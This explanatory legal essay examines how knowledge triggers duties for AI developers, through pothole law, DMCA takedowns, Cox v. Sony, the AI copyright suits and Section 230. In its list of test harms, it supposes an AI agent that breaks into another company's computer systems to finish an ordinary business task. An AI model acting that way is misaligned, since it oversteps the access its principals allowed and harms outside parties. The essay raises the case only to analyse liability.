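# Notice-triggered and proactive duties for developers of general-purpose AI models

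## What it means for a legal duty to depend on knowledge

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data, that can do many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or making pictures. It can also work as an agent, carrying out a job on a computer step by step with little supervision. The company that trains and releases the model is its developer, and the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. A company that builds someone else's model into its own product, or uses it in its own business, is a deployer.

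Lawmakers have two broad ways to make developers address the harm that models sometimes cause. Under a notice-triggered duty, a developer has to act only once someone has told it of a specific harm or unlawful item, or once it knows of that item in some other way. Under a proactive duty, it has to look for risks and reduce them before it receives any notice and before anyone is harmed. Similarly, a city can wait for residents to report potholes or send inspectors down every street each spring.

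That choice settles when a duty begins, but not what counts as knowing. Two statutes may both start the duty when a company gains knowledge and still treat the same company very differently, because under one only a written notice counts as knowledge, while under the other a court will count anything a careful company would have found out.

### From a written notice to "should have known"

New York City's rule on potholes has a strict notice requirement. In 2016 a woman sued the city over injuries from a fall in a pothole in a Brooklyn crosswalk. Under the city's "Pothole Law" she could win only if the transportation department had received written notice of that defect beforehand. According to another New York judgment, published by FindLaw, 15 days must also have passed after the notice without a repair. The state's trial lawyers long ago set up the Big Apple Pothole and Sidewalk Protection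 Corporation to give such notices, and it files maps that mark defects with coded symbols. The map for this neighbourhood showed a defect, but at a different spot from where she fell. In *Cohen v City of New York* (2026) a state appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claim against the city.

Formal notice is the narrowest thing that can count as knowledge, and very little else can substitute for it. In *Rosales v City of New York* (2025), a case about a fall on Broadway, the city's own search found 43 inspections, 78 permits, six notices of violation and four requests for corrective action at the location. The judge held that none of them gave notice of the particular depression in the road. A notice can also contain too little information to count. Under Article 16(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, a notice gives a hosting company knowledge of an item only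 if a diligent company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the item is illegal.

Suppose instead that nobody wrote to the city, but a city engineer walked across the Brooklyn crosswalk, saw the hole and recognised it as a hazard. The city then has actual knowledge. Even the Pothole Law partly allows for this. As Pospis Law's *Repairs to Pothole Over One Year Before Accident Defeats Injury Claim* (2014) explains, a claimant can rely on the city's own documents if those documents show, as clearly as a written notice would, that the city knew of the hazard and had a chance to fix it. For actual knowledge, *General Civil Definitions* (2022), a set of model jury instructions for Massachusetts, directs jurors to decide what the defendant in fact knew, not what a reasonable person would have known.

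A company has no mind of its own, so courts look at what its people knew and intended. Under the same instructions, a corporation knows what its employees and agents learn in the course of their jobs, and a claimant may combine what different people know. If one employee knows that a truck tore up the crosswalk and another knows that nobody has repaired it since, the employer knows both facts. Intent cannot be combined in this way, and at least one person must have had it.

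Red-flag knowledge is a step further from the written notice. A company has it when it is actually aware of facts that would make a violation obvious to a reasonable person, even if the company did not recognize the violation. Suppose the engineer had a photograph of the crosswalk on her desk that plainly showed a water-filled hollow, but she took the hollow for a shadow. She would have red-flag knowledge of the pothole but not actual knowledge. The term comes from US copyright law, and a federal appeals court gave it this meaning in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012). The copyright owners in that case argued that awareness of widespread copying was enough, but the court held that red-flag knowledge, like actual knowledge, must concern particular items.

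Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding learning a fact. For example, the head of the roads department hears from several crews that the crosswalk almost certainly has a hole in it, and takes it off the inspection list so that no report will exist. The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a competitor's deep fryer in a market where it carried no US patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed the competitor's patent and advised that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of those he had found. The US Supreme Court treated Pentalpha as knowing of the patent, and held that wilful blindness has two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact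 exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Merely knowing of a serious risk and carrying on is recklessness, which doesn't meet this test, so a roads chief who suspected a hole but didn't get round to checking would not be wilfully blind under it.

The last step is constructive knowledge. Suppose the hole sits in plain view in the crosswalk for eight months and no one from the city notices it. The city neither knew about the hole nor avoided knowing, but it should have known. New York's highest court stated the ordinary test in *Gordon v American Museum of Natural History* (1986), where a man had slipped on a piece of waxy paper on the museum's steps. The defect must be visible, and it must have existed long enough for the staff to discover and remedy it. The museum won because the paper could have landed there seconds earlier. In *Rosales*, the injured woman offered an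 expert's opinion that the road defect must have been there for a substantial time. The judge thought the opinion speculative, but evidence of that kind can support a claim of constructive knowledge, although it does not satisfy the Pothole Law.

Lawyers use the word "notice" for nearly all of this scale, which makes its levels harder to tell apart. In the Massachusetts instructions, a person is "on notice" of a fact if he knew or should have known it, even if no one sent him a letter.

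General awareness that such things happen does not count as knowledge for these duties. The museum was not liable merely because it knew that people drop litter, and a city does not know of a particular pothole because it knows that winter makes potholes. This matters for AI developers because they all know that their models sometimes produce false or harmful output. General awareness counts for much more in negligence suits over products, which usually involve the looser question of whether the maker could foresee that kind of harm.

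### Shields, damages and fines

Constructive knowledge comes close to a proactive duty, because a city that must pay for injuries caused by holes it should have found has a good reason to look for them. But a court considers what the city should have known only after somebody falls, whereas a regulator enforcing a proactive duty could fine the city for skipping inspections even if nobody fell.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability as long as it meets stated conditions. Often one condition is that the company does not know about a problem, or acts quickly once it does. Losing this protection does not in itself make the company liable. The Digital Services Act makes this explicit for the online companies it covers. Its exemptions establish only when a provider cannot be liable, and other law determines whether it is liable. So a website that ignores a notice about a pirated film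 loses a defence, but the film's owner still has to prove infringement. The Pothole Law works in much the same way, except that the city needs no notice of a hole it created through its own negligence.

A liability rule decides who pays after harm has occurred. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) applies the main American liability rules to frontier developers. In one of its examples, researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Under negligence, the developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care, which depends partly on what it should have known about the danger. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took all due care, so its knowledge is irrelevant. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing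 explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add new ones. They also typically decline to apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has been sold or has otherwise left the maker's possession.

An authority enforces regulatory duties with fines or other penalties. It does not have to show that anyone was harmed, only that the company did not do what the rule required, such as testing a model before release. Most proactive duties are regulatory, but a regulator can also write a duty that begins when the company learns something. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models commit to assessing risks before release, which is proactive, and to updating their safety report within a reasonable time after becoming aware that its reasoning no longer holds, which depends on knowledge.

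### How a developer comes to know

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code is also a convenient list of the sources of a developer's knowledge. Signing is voluntary, and the drafters had only about five to fifteen companies in mind.

A developer first learns how its model behaves from tests before release. Staff ask the model sets of questions, give it tasks, and attack it to make it misbehave (red-teaming). In human uplift studies, they measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Signatories also commit to open-ended testing to catch behaviour that nobody thought to test for. A bad result gives the developer actual knowledge that the model will do a certain thing when prompted a certain way, but there is not yet a victim or an unlawful item to remove.

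After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs of users' inputs and the model's outputs. Users complain through feedback buttons or incident forms. Outside researchers also find problems. Under the chapter, signatories commit, with exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for publishing. Staff can also watch public forums and known malware for signs of how people are using the model.

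Complaints and researchers' reports fit the scale easily because they work like letters about a pothole. Logs are harder to place, since a developer may hold millions of conversations that no employee has read, and it is not obvious whether it "knows" what is in them. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot plead ignorance of a risk identified in its own system's logs, any more than a drug company can call a side effect unforeseeable when its clinical data predicted it. That seems right where software has already flagged the conversation. The paper also argues that developers should be treated as knowing the risks reflected in their training data, though it acknowledges that courts have yet to work out the limits. For the developer of a model trained on a large share of everything people have written, this would amount to knowing about every danger on record, so the test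 would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) makes a narrower proposal, which ties constructive knowledge to capacity. Under it, an organisation should have known a fact if it had a reasonable opportunity and the technical means to know it but failed to. In the paper's notation, S(φ) is the best score the organisation could have achieved for establishing a fact φ, and a court may infer constructive knowledge when S(φ) reaches a threshold θ. One of its examples is a firm that misses a large money-laundering scheme because it kept old detection software after its competitors had moved to something far better. The formula leaves open what counts as reasonable, since θ is whatever a court thinks reasonable in the circumstances. The paper's more useful idea is that better tools increase what a company should have known. A developer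 that could cheaply have had a model read its logs has less excuse for not knowing what was in them than one that would have needed a large staff to do it.

All this assumes that the developer can observe how its model is used, which it often cannot. Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone can then download a copy, run it on private machines and alter it. The developer receives no logs from these copies and cannot recall them. It has only the results of its pre-release tests and whatever becomes public.

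When a model is inside another firm's product, its developer usually has limited knowledge of how it is used. If the deployer sends requests to the developer's servers, the developer sees the text going in and out, but usually not who the end user is, what the deployer's software did with the answer, or whether anyone was harmed. If the deployer runs the model on its own machines, the developer may see nothing. The code reflects these limits, in that signatories commit to monitoring the model inside a finished product where they provide or deploy that product themselves.

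Victims often can't supply the missing information either. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login a criminal has stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company developed it. The developer may not have the information either. The EU code's drafters say developers should start documenting before anything goes wrong, because information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time the company first hears of it.

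### Four test harms

Rules that look alike in the abstract work differently when applied to particular harms. The four harms below differ in who could send a notice and whether it could arrive in time to help.

- A user asks an image model for a picture and receives a near-copy of a photograph that is under copyright.
- A chatbot states, to anyone who enters a certain person's name, that this person has committed a crime, and the statement is false.
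- A user gives an AI agent an ordinary business task, and the agent breaks into another company's computer systems in order to complete it.
- A model gives someone practical help in making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that could kill many people, a danger that Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, trace back to the development stage, when a thief could already steal the model and misuse it.

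## The US copyright safe harbour: removal after notice

Copyright owners have used a notice-triggered duty on the internet since the late 1990s. At that time, companies that stored files for their users risked having to pay for the pirated songs among them. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts how these companies got Congress to limit the risk in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 512 of the Act contains four safe harbours. One is for companies that only carry traffic, such as internet access providers, one is for temporary copies, and one is for links. The fourth, Section 512(c), is for hosts, the companies that store what their users upload.

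### From upload to takedown

In January 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit applied section 512(c) to YouTube in *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc* (published by FindLaw). Athos owns the rights to many classic Mexican and Latin American films, and users kept posting them on YouTube.

To qualify for the safe harbour, YouTube must meet some conditions before anyone complains. It must provide an online service, as nearly every website does, and the film must be on the site because a user chose to store it there. It must have named an agent to receive notices and registered that agent with the US Copyright Office. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and reasonably carry it out. The Act defines neither that phrase nor "repeat infringer".

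Athos then sends a notice. It must identify the film and include enough information for YouTube to find the particular copy, usually a web address. The sender must also sign the notice, give contact details, state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorised the upload, and confirm under penalty of perjury that it may act for the owner. If Athos wrote only that the site is full of its films, the letter would have no effect, and a court could not use it as evidence that YouTube knew about any of them.

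Once a valid notice arrives, YouTube must act "expeditiously" to remove the film or block access to it. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days. YouTube then tells the uploader, who may have had permission or a good legal defence. The uploader can send a counter-notice stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. YouTube passes this on to Athos and puts the film back after 10 to 14 business days, unless Athos has sued the uploader. If YouTube follows these steps, it is not liable to the uploader for taking down a lawful video.

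A host also has to act when it has actual or red-flag knowledge of an infringement, even if nobody has sent it a notice. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. Under section 512(m), however, it does not have to monitor its service or look for infringement to keep the safe harbour.

### What a host must have noticed

If general awareness of piracy counted as red-flag knowledge, a host could keep its protection only by searching its whole site, which it need not do under section 512(m). The rule in *Viacom* avoids this conflict by requiring knowledge of particular items. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reasoned that a host can promptly remove only what it can identify. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached the same conclusion a year later in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital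 Partners*.

The Second Circuit further narrowed red-flag knowledge in Capitol Records' suit against the video site Vimeo. In 2016 it held that an employee does not gain red-flag knowledge merely by watching a video that contains a well-known song, because the employee cannot be expected to know whether the user had a licence or could claim fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A host has no duty to investigate facts that raise only a suspicion of infringement. In 2025 the court ruled for Vimeo again, although its staff had promoted some of the videos, for example on a "Staff Picks" channel. It held that this promotion did not give Vimeo the right and ability to control infringement, because staff had intervened in only a tiny percentage of uploads and users could still post what they liked.

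Athos argued that YouTube's technology gave it the required specific knowledge. YouTube computes a hash, a string of characters that identifies a video, for every upload. Athos claimed that once it had reported one copy of a film, YouTube could find the others by comparing hashes and therefore knew about them. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument. YouTube does not run its matching tools across the site on its own initiative, and the tools need input from a copyright owner. A match also shows only that two videos are alike. The second might come from a licensee or be fair use, and no tool in evidence could tell the difference. The judges expressed no view on a host with different technology. That reservation may become important because a host could now ask a language model to read the licence terms and assess each match, which would make it harder to argue that software can only list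 possible infringements.

The leading treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, rejects the specificity rule. The clause on actual knowledge refers to particular "material", while the red-flag clause refers only to apparent "infringing activity". On the treatise's reading, a chief executive might have red-flag knowledge after reading a news article that describes the site as a den of piracy. The Eleventh Circuit doubted that this reading could work for a video host, which would have to search everything and still not know whether it had removed enough. The court did not have to settle the question, because Athos relied mainly on the number of its notices, and even the treatise accepts that tens of thousands of notices oblige a host to remove only the items they name.

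A host therefore gains no legal advantage by looking for infringements. If it finds an obvious one, it must remove it or lose its protection, while a host that never looks stays protected without that work. The wilful blindness doctrine limits this, but only where a host avoids learning of specific infringements. Under the Vimeo rulings, employees can watch and promote videos without the host automatically losing its safe harbour, which makes looking less risky but gives the host no reason to do it.

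### Takedown in practice

The system leaves most of the searching to copyright owners, some of whom have compared the process to Whack-A-Mole. Athos hired a law firm to find copies by hand and send a separate request for each. YouTube removed the copies named in the requests, but others stayed up.

Notices also affect lawful material. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, the company had sent a notice against a mother's short home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. The Ninth Circuit held that a sender must consider fair use before stating that a use is unauthorised, but a sender who does so and honestly reaches the wrong conclusion is not liable. The host risks losing its own protection if it refuses a valid notice and risks very little if it complies, so it has little reason to take the uploader's side.

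YouTube does some of its most effective filtering voluntarily. Under its Content ID system, a copyright owner supplies a reference file and chooses for each region whether YouTube should remove matching videos, track them or let the owner earn money from them. YouTube offers this only to owners who can show that they need it, have the resources to manage their rights and understand the copyright system, because misuse could cause serious disruption. Any owner who reports a video can ask YouTube to block exact or nearly exact copies in future. Athos turned down Content ID because it considered the contract "monopolistic and abusive". A host can evidently have commercial reasons to do proactive work that the law doesn't require, but it then sets the terms and decides who may take part.

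### Cox v. Sony and the limits of notice

If a host loses the safe harbour, its liability depends on ordinary copyright law. The Supreme Court changed that law on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

In 2013 and 2014, record labels sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices, each linking an alleged infringement to the internet address of a Cox customer. Cox could not take the files down because they were on its customers' computers, but the labels argued that it had to act against the customers. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests. Over the two years it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. In an earlier case, an appeals court had held that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbour because of how it handled repeat infringers.

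US copyright law can hold a company liable for its customers' copying in two main ways. For more than 50 years, appeals courts treated a company as a contributory infringer if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. A company is vicariously liable, even without that knowledge, if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. The jury found Cox liable on both grounds and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeals court threw out the vicarious finding because customers paid the same flat fee whether they infringed or not. It upheld the contributory finding because Cox knew of specific repeat infringers and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

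All nine justices sided with Cox. Writing for seven of them, Justice Thomas held that a provider is a contributory infringer only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show this only by proving that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. It is not enough that the provider kept serving particular customers it knew were infringing.

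Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting, under which knowledge can be evidence of intent. She thought the notices fell short even under those rules, because each identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have used to infringe. She also warned that the majority's rule would make the safe harbour obsolete, since access providers could now ignore infringement even when they knew about it. Ochoa expects hosts to keep their takedown procedures because they can still face vicarious liability, or liability for copying or displaying the material themselves, neither of which depends on knowledge or intent.

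Lower courts may not fully follow the majority in *Cox*. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a suit by a photographer's company that had sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices and alleged that Twitter did nothing. Six days after *Cox*, a California court let the claims proceed, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter allegedly had not. This is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that failing to act on known infringement does not prove intent. The ruling was also preliminary, so the judge had to assume that the allegations were true.

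### Knowledge in the suits against AI developers

Courts had already begun to consider what an AI developer knows about copying by its users. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that their models could reproduce its articles nearly word for word. It included a contributory infringement claim in case a court decided that users, rather than the companies, had made the copies. In April 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York let this claim proceed under the Second Circuit's standard, which covers a company that knows or has "reason to know" of infringement. According to the National Law Review, the judge pointed to widely publicised examples, statements by OpenAI representatives about internal disagreements over copyright, and the newspaper's own complaints to the companies. These gave the companies at least a reason to investigate.

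The Ninth Circuit's stricter standard required actual knowledge of specific infringements, or wilful blindness to them. Under that standard, eight music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic over song lyrics that its model Claude reproduced. A judge dismissed their contributory claim in March 2025 because they had not alleged specific infringements by users or Anthropic's knowledge of them, according to *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits.

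In their amended complaint, the publishers alleged that Anthropic built its guardrails, the filters meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, after detecting specific infringing outputs. They also alleged that Anthropic collected prompts and outputs to improve the filters, learned of each prompt that triggered one, and studied cases in which users had bypassed them. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that these allegations, which Anthropic denied, would amount to actual knowledge if true.

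This shows how a knowledge test can penalise a developer for monitoring its own system, since the publishers would have had much less to allege against a company that had built no filters and studied no logs. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a post for the *Columbia Business Law Review*, argues that requiring actual knowledge encourages AI companies to ignore obvious risks. New York's standard weakens that incentive, because a company with good reason to investigate gains little by refusing to.

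The California order also allowed a claim under a different part of the DMCA, which forbids a company from removing copyright information, such as an author's name, if it has reasonable grounds to know that this will conceal infringement. The publishers alleged that Anthropic's founders had compared two programs for extracting text from web pages and chosen the one that removed copyright notices more thoroughly. They also quoted a 2020 research paper to argue that some of the founders knew that models memorise training text. *Cox* did not concern this kind of claim, so a developer's technical comparisons and published research can still be used as evidence against it.

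For contributory claims, though, *Cox* made most of the argument about knowledge irrelevant. The Times, the Daily News and the publisher Ziff Davis gave up their material-contribution claims. In August 2026 the New York judge dismissed those claims and refused to let the two newspapers add new contributory theories against Microsoft (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) has since relied on that ruling in a brief against book authors in the same litigation. The image company Midjourney made a similar argument against film and television studios, according to Mealey's report *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

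Plaintiffs have started to look for evidence of intent instead. Within two weeks of *Cox*, Concord and its fellow publishers moved a contributory claim from Anthropic to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, probably to focus on the two men's intent, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted in *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026). Authors suing the chipmaker NVIDIA allege that it gave customers scripts whose only purpose was to download and prepare The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. In May 2026, Frankfurt Kurnit reports, a judge let that claim continue because the scripts, unlike the software toolkit around them, plausibly had no lawful use.

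Under the new test, the guardrails that supported the contributory claim against Anthropic in 2025 would instead help a developer defend itself. Cox's warnings and suspensions counted as evidence that it discouraged infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), where the Supreme Court found that file-sharing companies had promoted piracy, their failure to develop filters helped prove intent, although it would not have been enough alone.

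Knowledge still affects how much a developer pays. A court needs no proof of knowledge to hold a developer liable for copies the developer itself made, but the maximum statutory damages rise from $30,000 to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. A photographer who discovers that an image model produces near-copies of her picture can therefore strengthen her case by writing to the developer. After *Cox*, though, the developer does not become a contributory infringer merely by failing to act on her letter. Her better claims are that the developer itself copied the photograph or that it is vicariously liable, and neither requires a notice.

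### Can a model's output come within section 512(c)?

Section 512(c) can protect a host from those remaining claims, so a chatbot company could try to use the safe harbour against them. The company would probably count as a service provider, and it stores conversations for its users. But the safe harbour covers infringement "by reason of the storage" of material at a user's direction. The photographer complains that the model made the copy, which happened before anyone stored it.

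The procedure is also hard to apply to chatbots. A company that lets people use its chatbot without an account can't easily identify repeat infringers. The photographer cannot give the location of a picture in a stranger's private conversation, and removing it would not stop the model from making another. If the user posts the picture on a photo-sharing site, the photographer can send that site an ordinary notice, but the notice does not affect the model. Courts in China and Germany have begun to deal with generated output directly.

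*From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) proposes a new section of the Act that would give companies immunity if they met duties specific to their role. Data suppliers would have to disclose where their data came from. Developers would have to curate their datasets, reduce memorisation and watermark output. Deployers would have to filter output, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers. An "AI Division" in the Copyright Office would certify and audit companies and endorse technical standards developed with industry. The scheme would keep the legal form of section 512, including a role for complaints, but would largely reverse section 512(m), because most of the duties would apply before anyone complained.

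Immunity is useful only if a company would otherwise face liability, and *Cox*, decided after the proposal appeared, removed much of that liability. Developers might still want protection from direct and vicarious claims, but some would probably risk litigation rather than accept audits. Technical standards could also go out of date quickly, leaving a certified developer with immunity for methods that its competitors had abandoned. And a developer that had fulfilled its duties could release a model's weights, and a user could then run the model without the deployer's filter. The photographer would then have a claim only against that user, whom she might not be able to find.

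Vicarious liability poses a different problem, because it can penalise developers for keeping control of their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block prompts, suspend accounts and withdraw old versions, and these powers tend to show a right and ability to supervise users. A company that publishes the weights and has no further contact with users is harder to hold liable. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction in earlier file-sharing cases. It held that Napster, which kept a central index of the music files its users shared, was probably vicariously liable, but it rejected vicarious liability for Grokster's decentralised software, a ruling the Supreme Court later reversed on other grounds. Yet a continuing relationship with users also lets a developer improve its safeguards after release.

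One proposed remedy, based on product liability law, would make a developer liable if a feasible change in its design, policies or procedures would have reduced infringement without an unacceptable loss of usefulness. Courts could consider whether the developer had tested the model for copying, filtered its output and acted against repeat infringers. The developer would also have to justify publishing the weights, and could not use publication to avoid responsibility.

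But the incentive to give up control is probably weaker than it looks. A developer that sells access to its model has a strong commercial reason to keep it on its own servers. Control alone also does not create vicarious liability, because the company must benefit directly from the infringement. In the Concord case, the judge provisionally accepted that Anthropic might benefit directly, because it allegedly earned money each time a user requested lyrics and again when Claude supplied them. A developer that charged a flat subscription could argue, as Cox did, that it earned the same regardless of what its users copied.

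The remedy also has drawbacks. Judges would have to decide, perhaps years later, which safeguards were practical when the model was released. Developers might hesitate to invent better safeguards if each invention raised the standard they had to meet. Congress would probably have to enact the remedy, since the majority in *Cox* refused to extend contributory liability beyond the Court's earlier decisions.

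## Section 230: protection even after notice

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services far more than the copyright safe harbour does. It covers defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. If a user posts a false accusation on a website and the victim reports it, the website can leave it up and still owe the victim nothing. Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so copyright owners still use the DMCA.

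American defamation law has long applied different standards to publishers and distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, can be liable for a defamatory statement without proof that it knew the statement was there. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statement. When people began posting messages online, courts had to decide which standard applied to the companies that carried them.

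### A penalty for moderating

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, an online service, as a distributor. CompuServe's Journalism Forum, which another company managed under contract, carried a publication called Rumorville that allegedly defamed a competitor. CompuServe had no chance to read Rumorville before it went online. According to Internet Library, a digest of internet cases, the judge reasoned that CompuServe had no more editorial control over Rumorville than a library or newsstand would. The claimants lost because they had no evidence that CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements.

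Four years later a New York trial judge, Stuart Ain, treated the rival service Prodigy as a publisher. An unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family-oriented service and compared itself to a newspaper. It used software to screen posts for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" enforced guidelines and could delete messages. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995) agreed that courts should generally treat bulletin boards like bookshops, but he held that Prodigy had to accept greater liability because it had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control.

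After these rulings, a service that moderated its users' posts risked more liability than one that ignored them. Ain considered the objection that services would stop moderating, but he thought the market would compensate those that continued, since some customers wanted a family-oriented service. Customers may pay for a service that removes swear words, but they have much less reason to pay for one that protects a stranger's reputation.

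Ain noted that a bill before Congress might override his ruling, and within a year it did. Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service that gives many people access to a server. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The subsection makes no exception for a service that knows what its users have posted.

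Subsection (c)(2) protects a service's good-faith efforts to moderate objectionable content, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). A service in Prodigy's position can now screen posts and delete some without becoming liable as a publisher for those it misses.

### Zeran's phone calls

On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the post. Zeran could not change the number because he needed it for his business. He phoned AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction. More advertisements followed. By 30 April Zeran was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes,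 and the death threats multiplied after an Oklahoma City radio announcer read out the first post. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to retract them and failing to screen for new ones.

In *Zeran v. America Online*, Zeran argued that Congress had protected services only from being treated as publishers, so AOL was liable as a distributor once he had notified it of defamatory posts. Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and several nearby states. He wrote that in defamation law, repeating a statement or failing to remove it counts as publishing it, so distributors are a kind of publisher. He added that a service that receives a notice has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, which is a publisher's job.

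A critical FindLaw article, *Zeran v. AOL*, argues that Congress was concerned with publisher liability like that imposed in *Stratton Oakmont*. Congress could have cured that problem by giving every service the distributor standard. Justice Clarence Thomas criticised the prevailing reading on similar grounds in 2020. The Texas Supreme Court considered his criticism in *In re Facebook* (2021) and noted Wilkinson's answer that distributor liability is in some ways a subset of publisher liability. The word "publisher" can be read to include or exclude distributors, so the prevailing reading depends heavily on Wilkinson's practical argument, which has four premises.

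He first argued that an online service with millions of users could not handle the volume of complaints, though a newspaper might. Each complaint would require a quick investigation, a legal judgment and a decision about whether to risk leaving the post up. Language models have weakened this argument because they can now read a complaint and the post in seconds. But they usually cannot find out whether a stranger really committed fraud, and that kind of fact often decides a defamation case.

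He also expected services to remove too much. A service would be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so it would delete anything that drew a complaint, whether or not the post was defamatory. Experience with DMCA takedowns supports this prediction, even though uploaders can send counter-notices.

Anyone who disliked a post could also "notify" the service at no cost and create the basis for a lawsuit. This objection is stronger against an informal notice rule than against notice rules in general. A year after *Zeran*, Congress set formal requirements for copyright notices in the DMCA. It could have done the same for defamation, or required a court judgment before a service had to act. Wilkinson could not write such a procedure himself, because he was interpreting a law that had none.

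Lastly, Wilkinson argued that notice liability would discourage services from screening posts, because screening would turn up more potentially defamatory ones and knowing about them would create "a stronger basis for liability". This is a milder form of the *Stratton Oakmont* problem, and it arises whenever a company's own discoveries count as knowledge, as they did under the distributor standard. A rule like New York's Pothole Law would largely avoid it if only a written complaint from outside could trigger the duty.

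So the argument is good against the rule Zeran proposed, but it doesn't exclude a more carefully designed one. The ruling also left Zeran without a remedy, although AOL had agreed on the first day that the post should come down. Wilkinson pointed out that the person who wrote a defamatory post remains liable, but nobody had identified that person, which Zeran blamed on AOL's poor records. The ruling also protects a service that ignores every complaint as fully as one that moderates carefully, so although it removes a reason not to look for harmful posts, it doesn't give services a reason to look for them.

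Some courts have recently narrowed the protection. In 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's case against Meta over Instagram to proceed. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) that the opinion may eliminate Section 230's protection in that state. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. The technology site Techdirt objected that the law is useful mainly because it ends weak cases before they become expensive.

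### Who provides a model's output?

Subsection (c)(1) protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provided. If a chatbot tells anyone who enters a certain man's name that he committed a crime, the developer has to identify another provider of that statement to claim the protection. It could point to the people who wrote the training text, the user, or the model itself.

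Developers can argue that a model only rearranges what others have written in its training text. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, replies that this argument should fail if the false claim did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people build their sentences from words they have encountered and are still liable for defamation. The developer's argument is much stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. Many products fall in between, such as the summaries that Google places above its search results. A Munich court, applying German law, treated these summaries as Google's own content and found that they had linked two publishers to scams when none of the cited sources did so, according to Techdirt's *liability* page.

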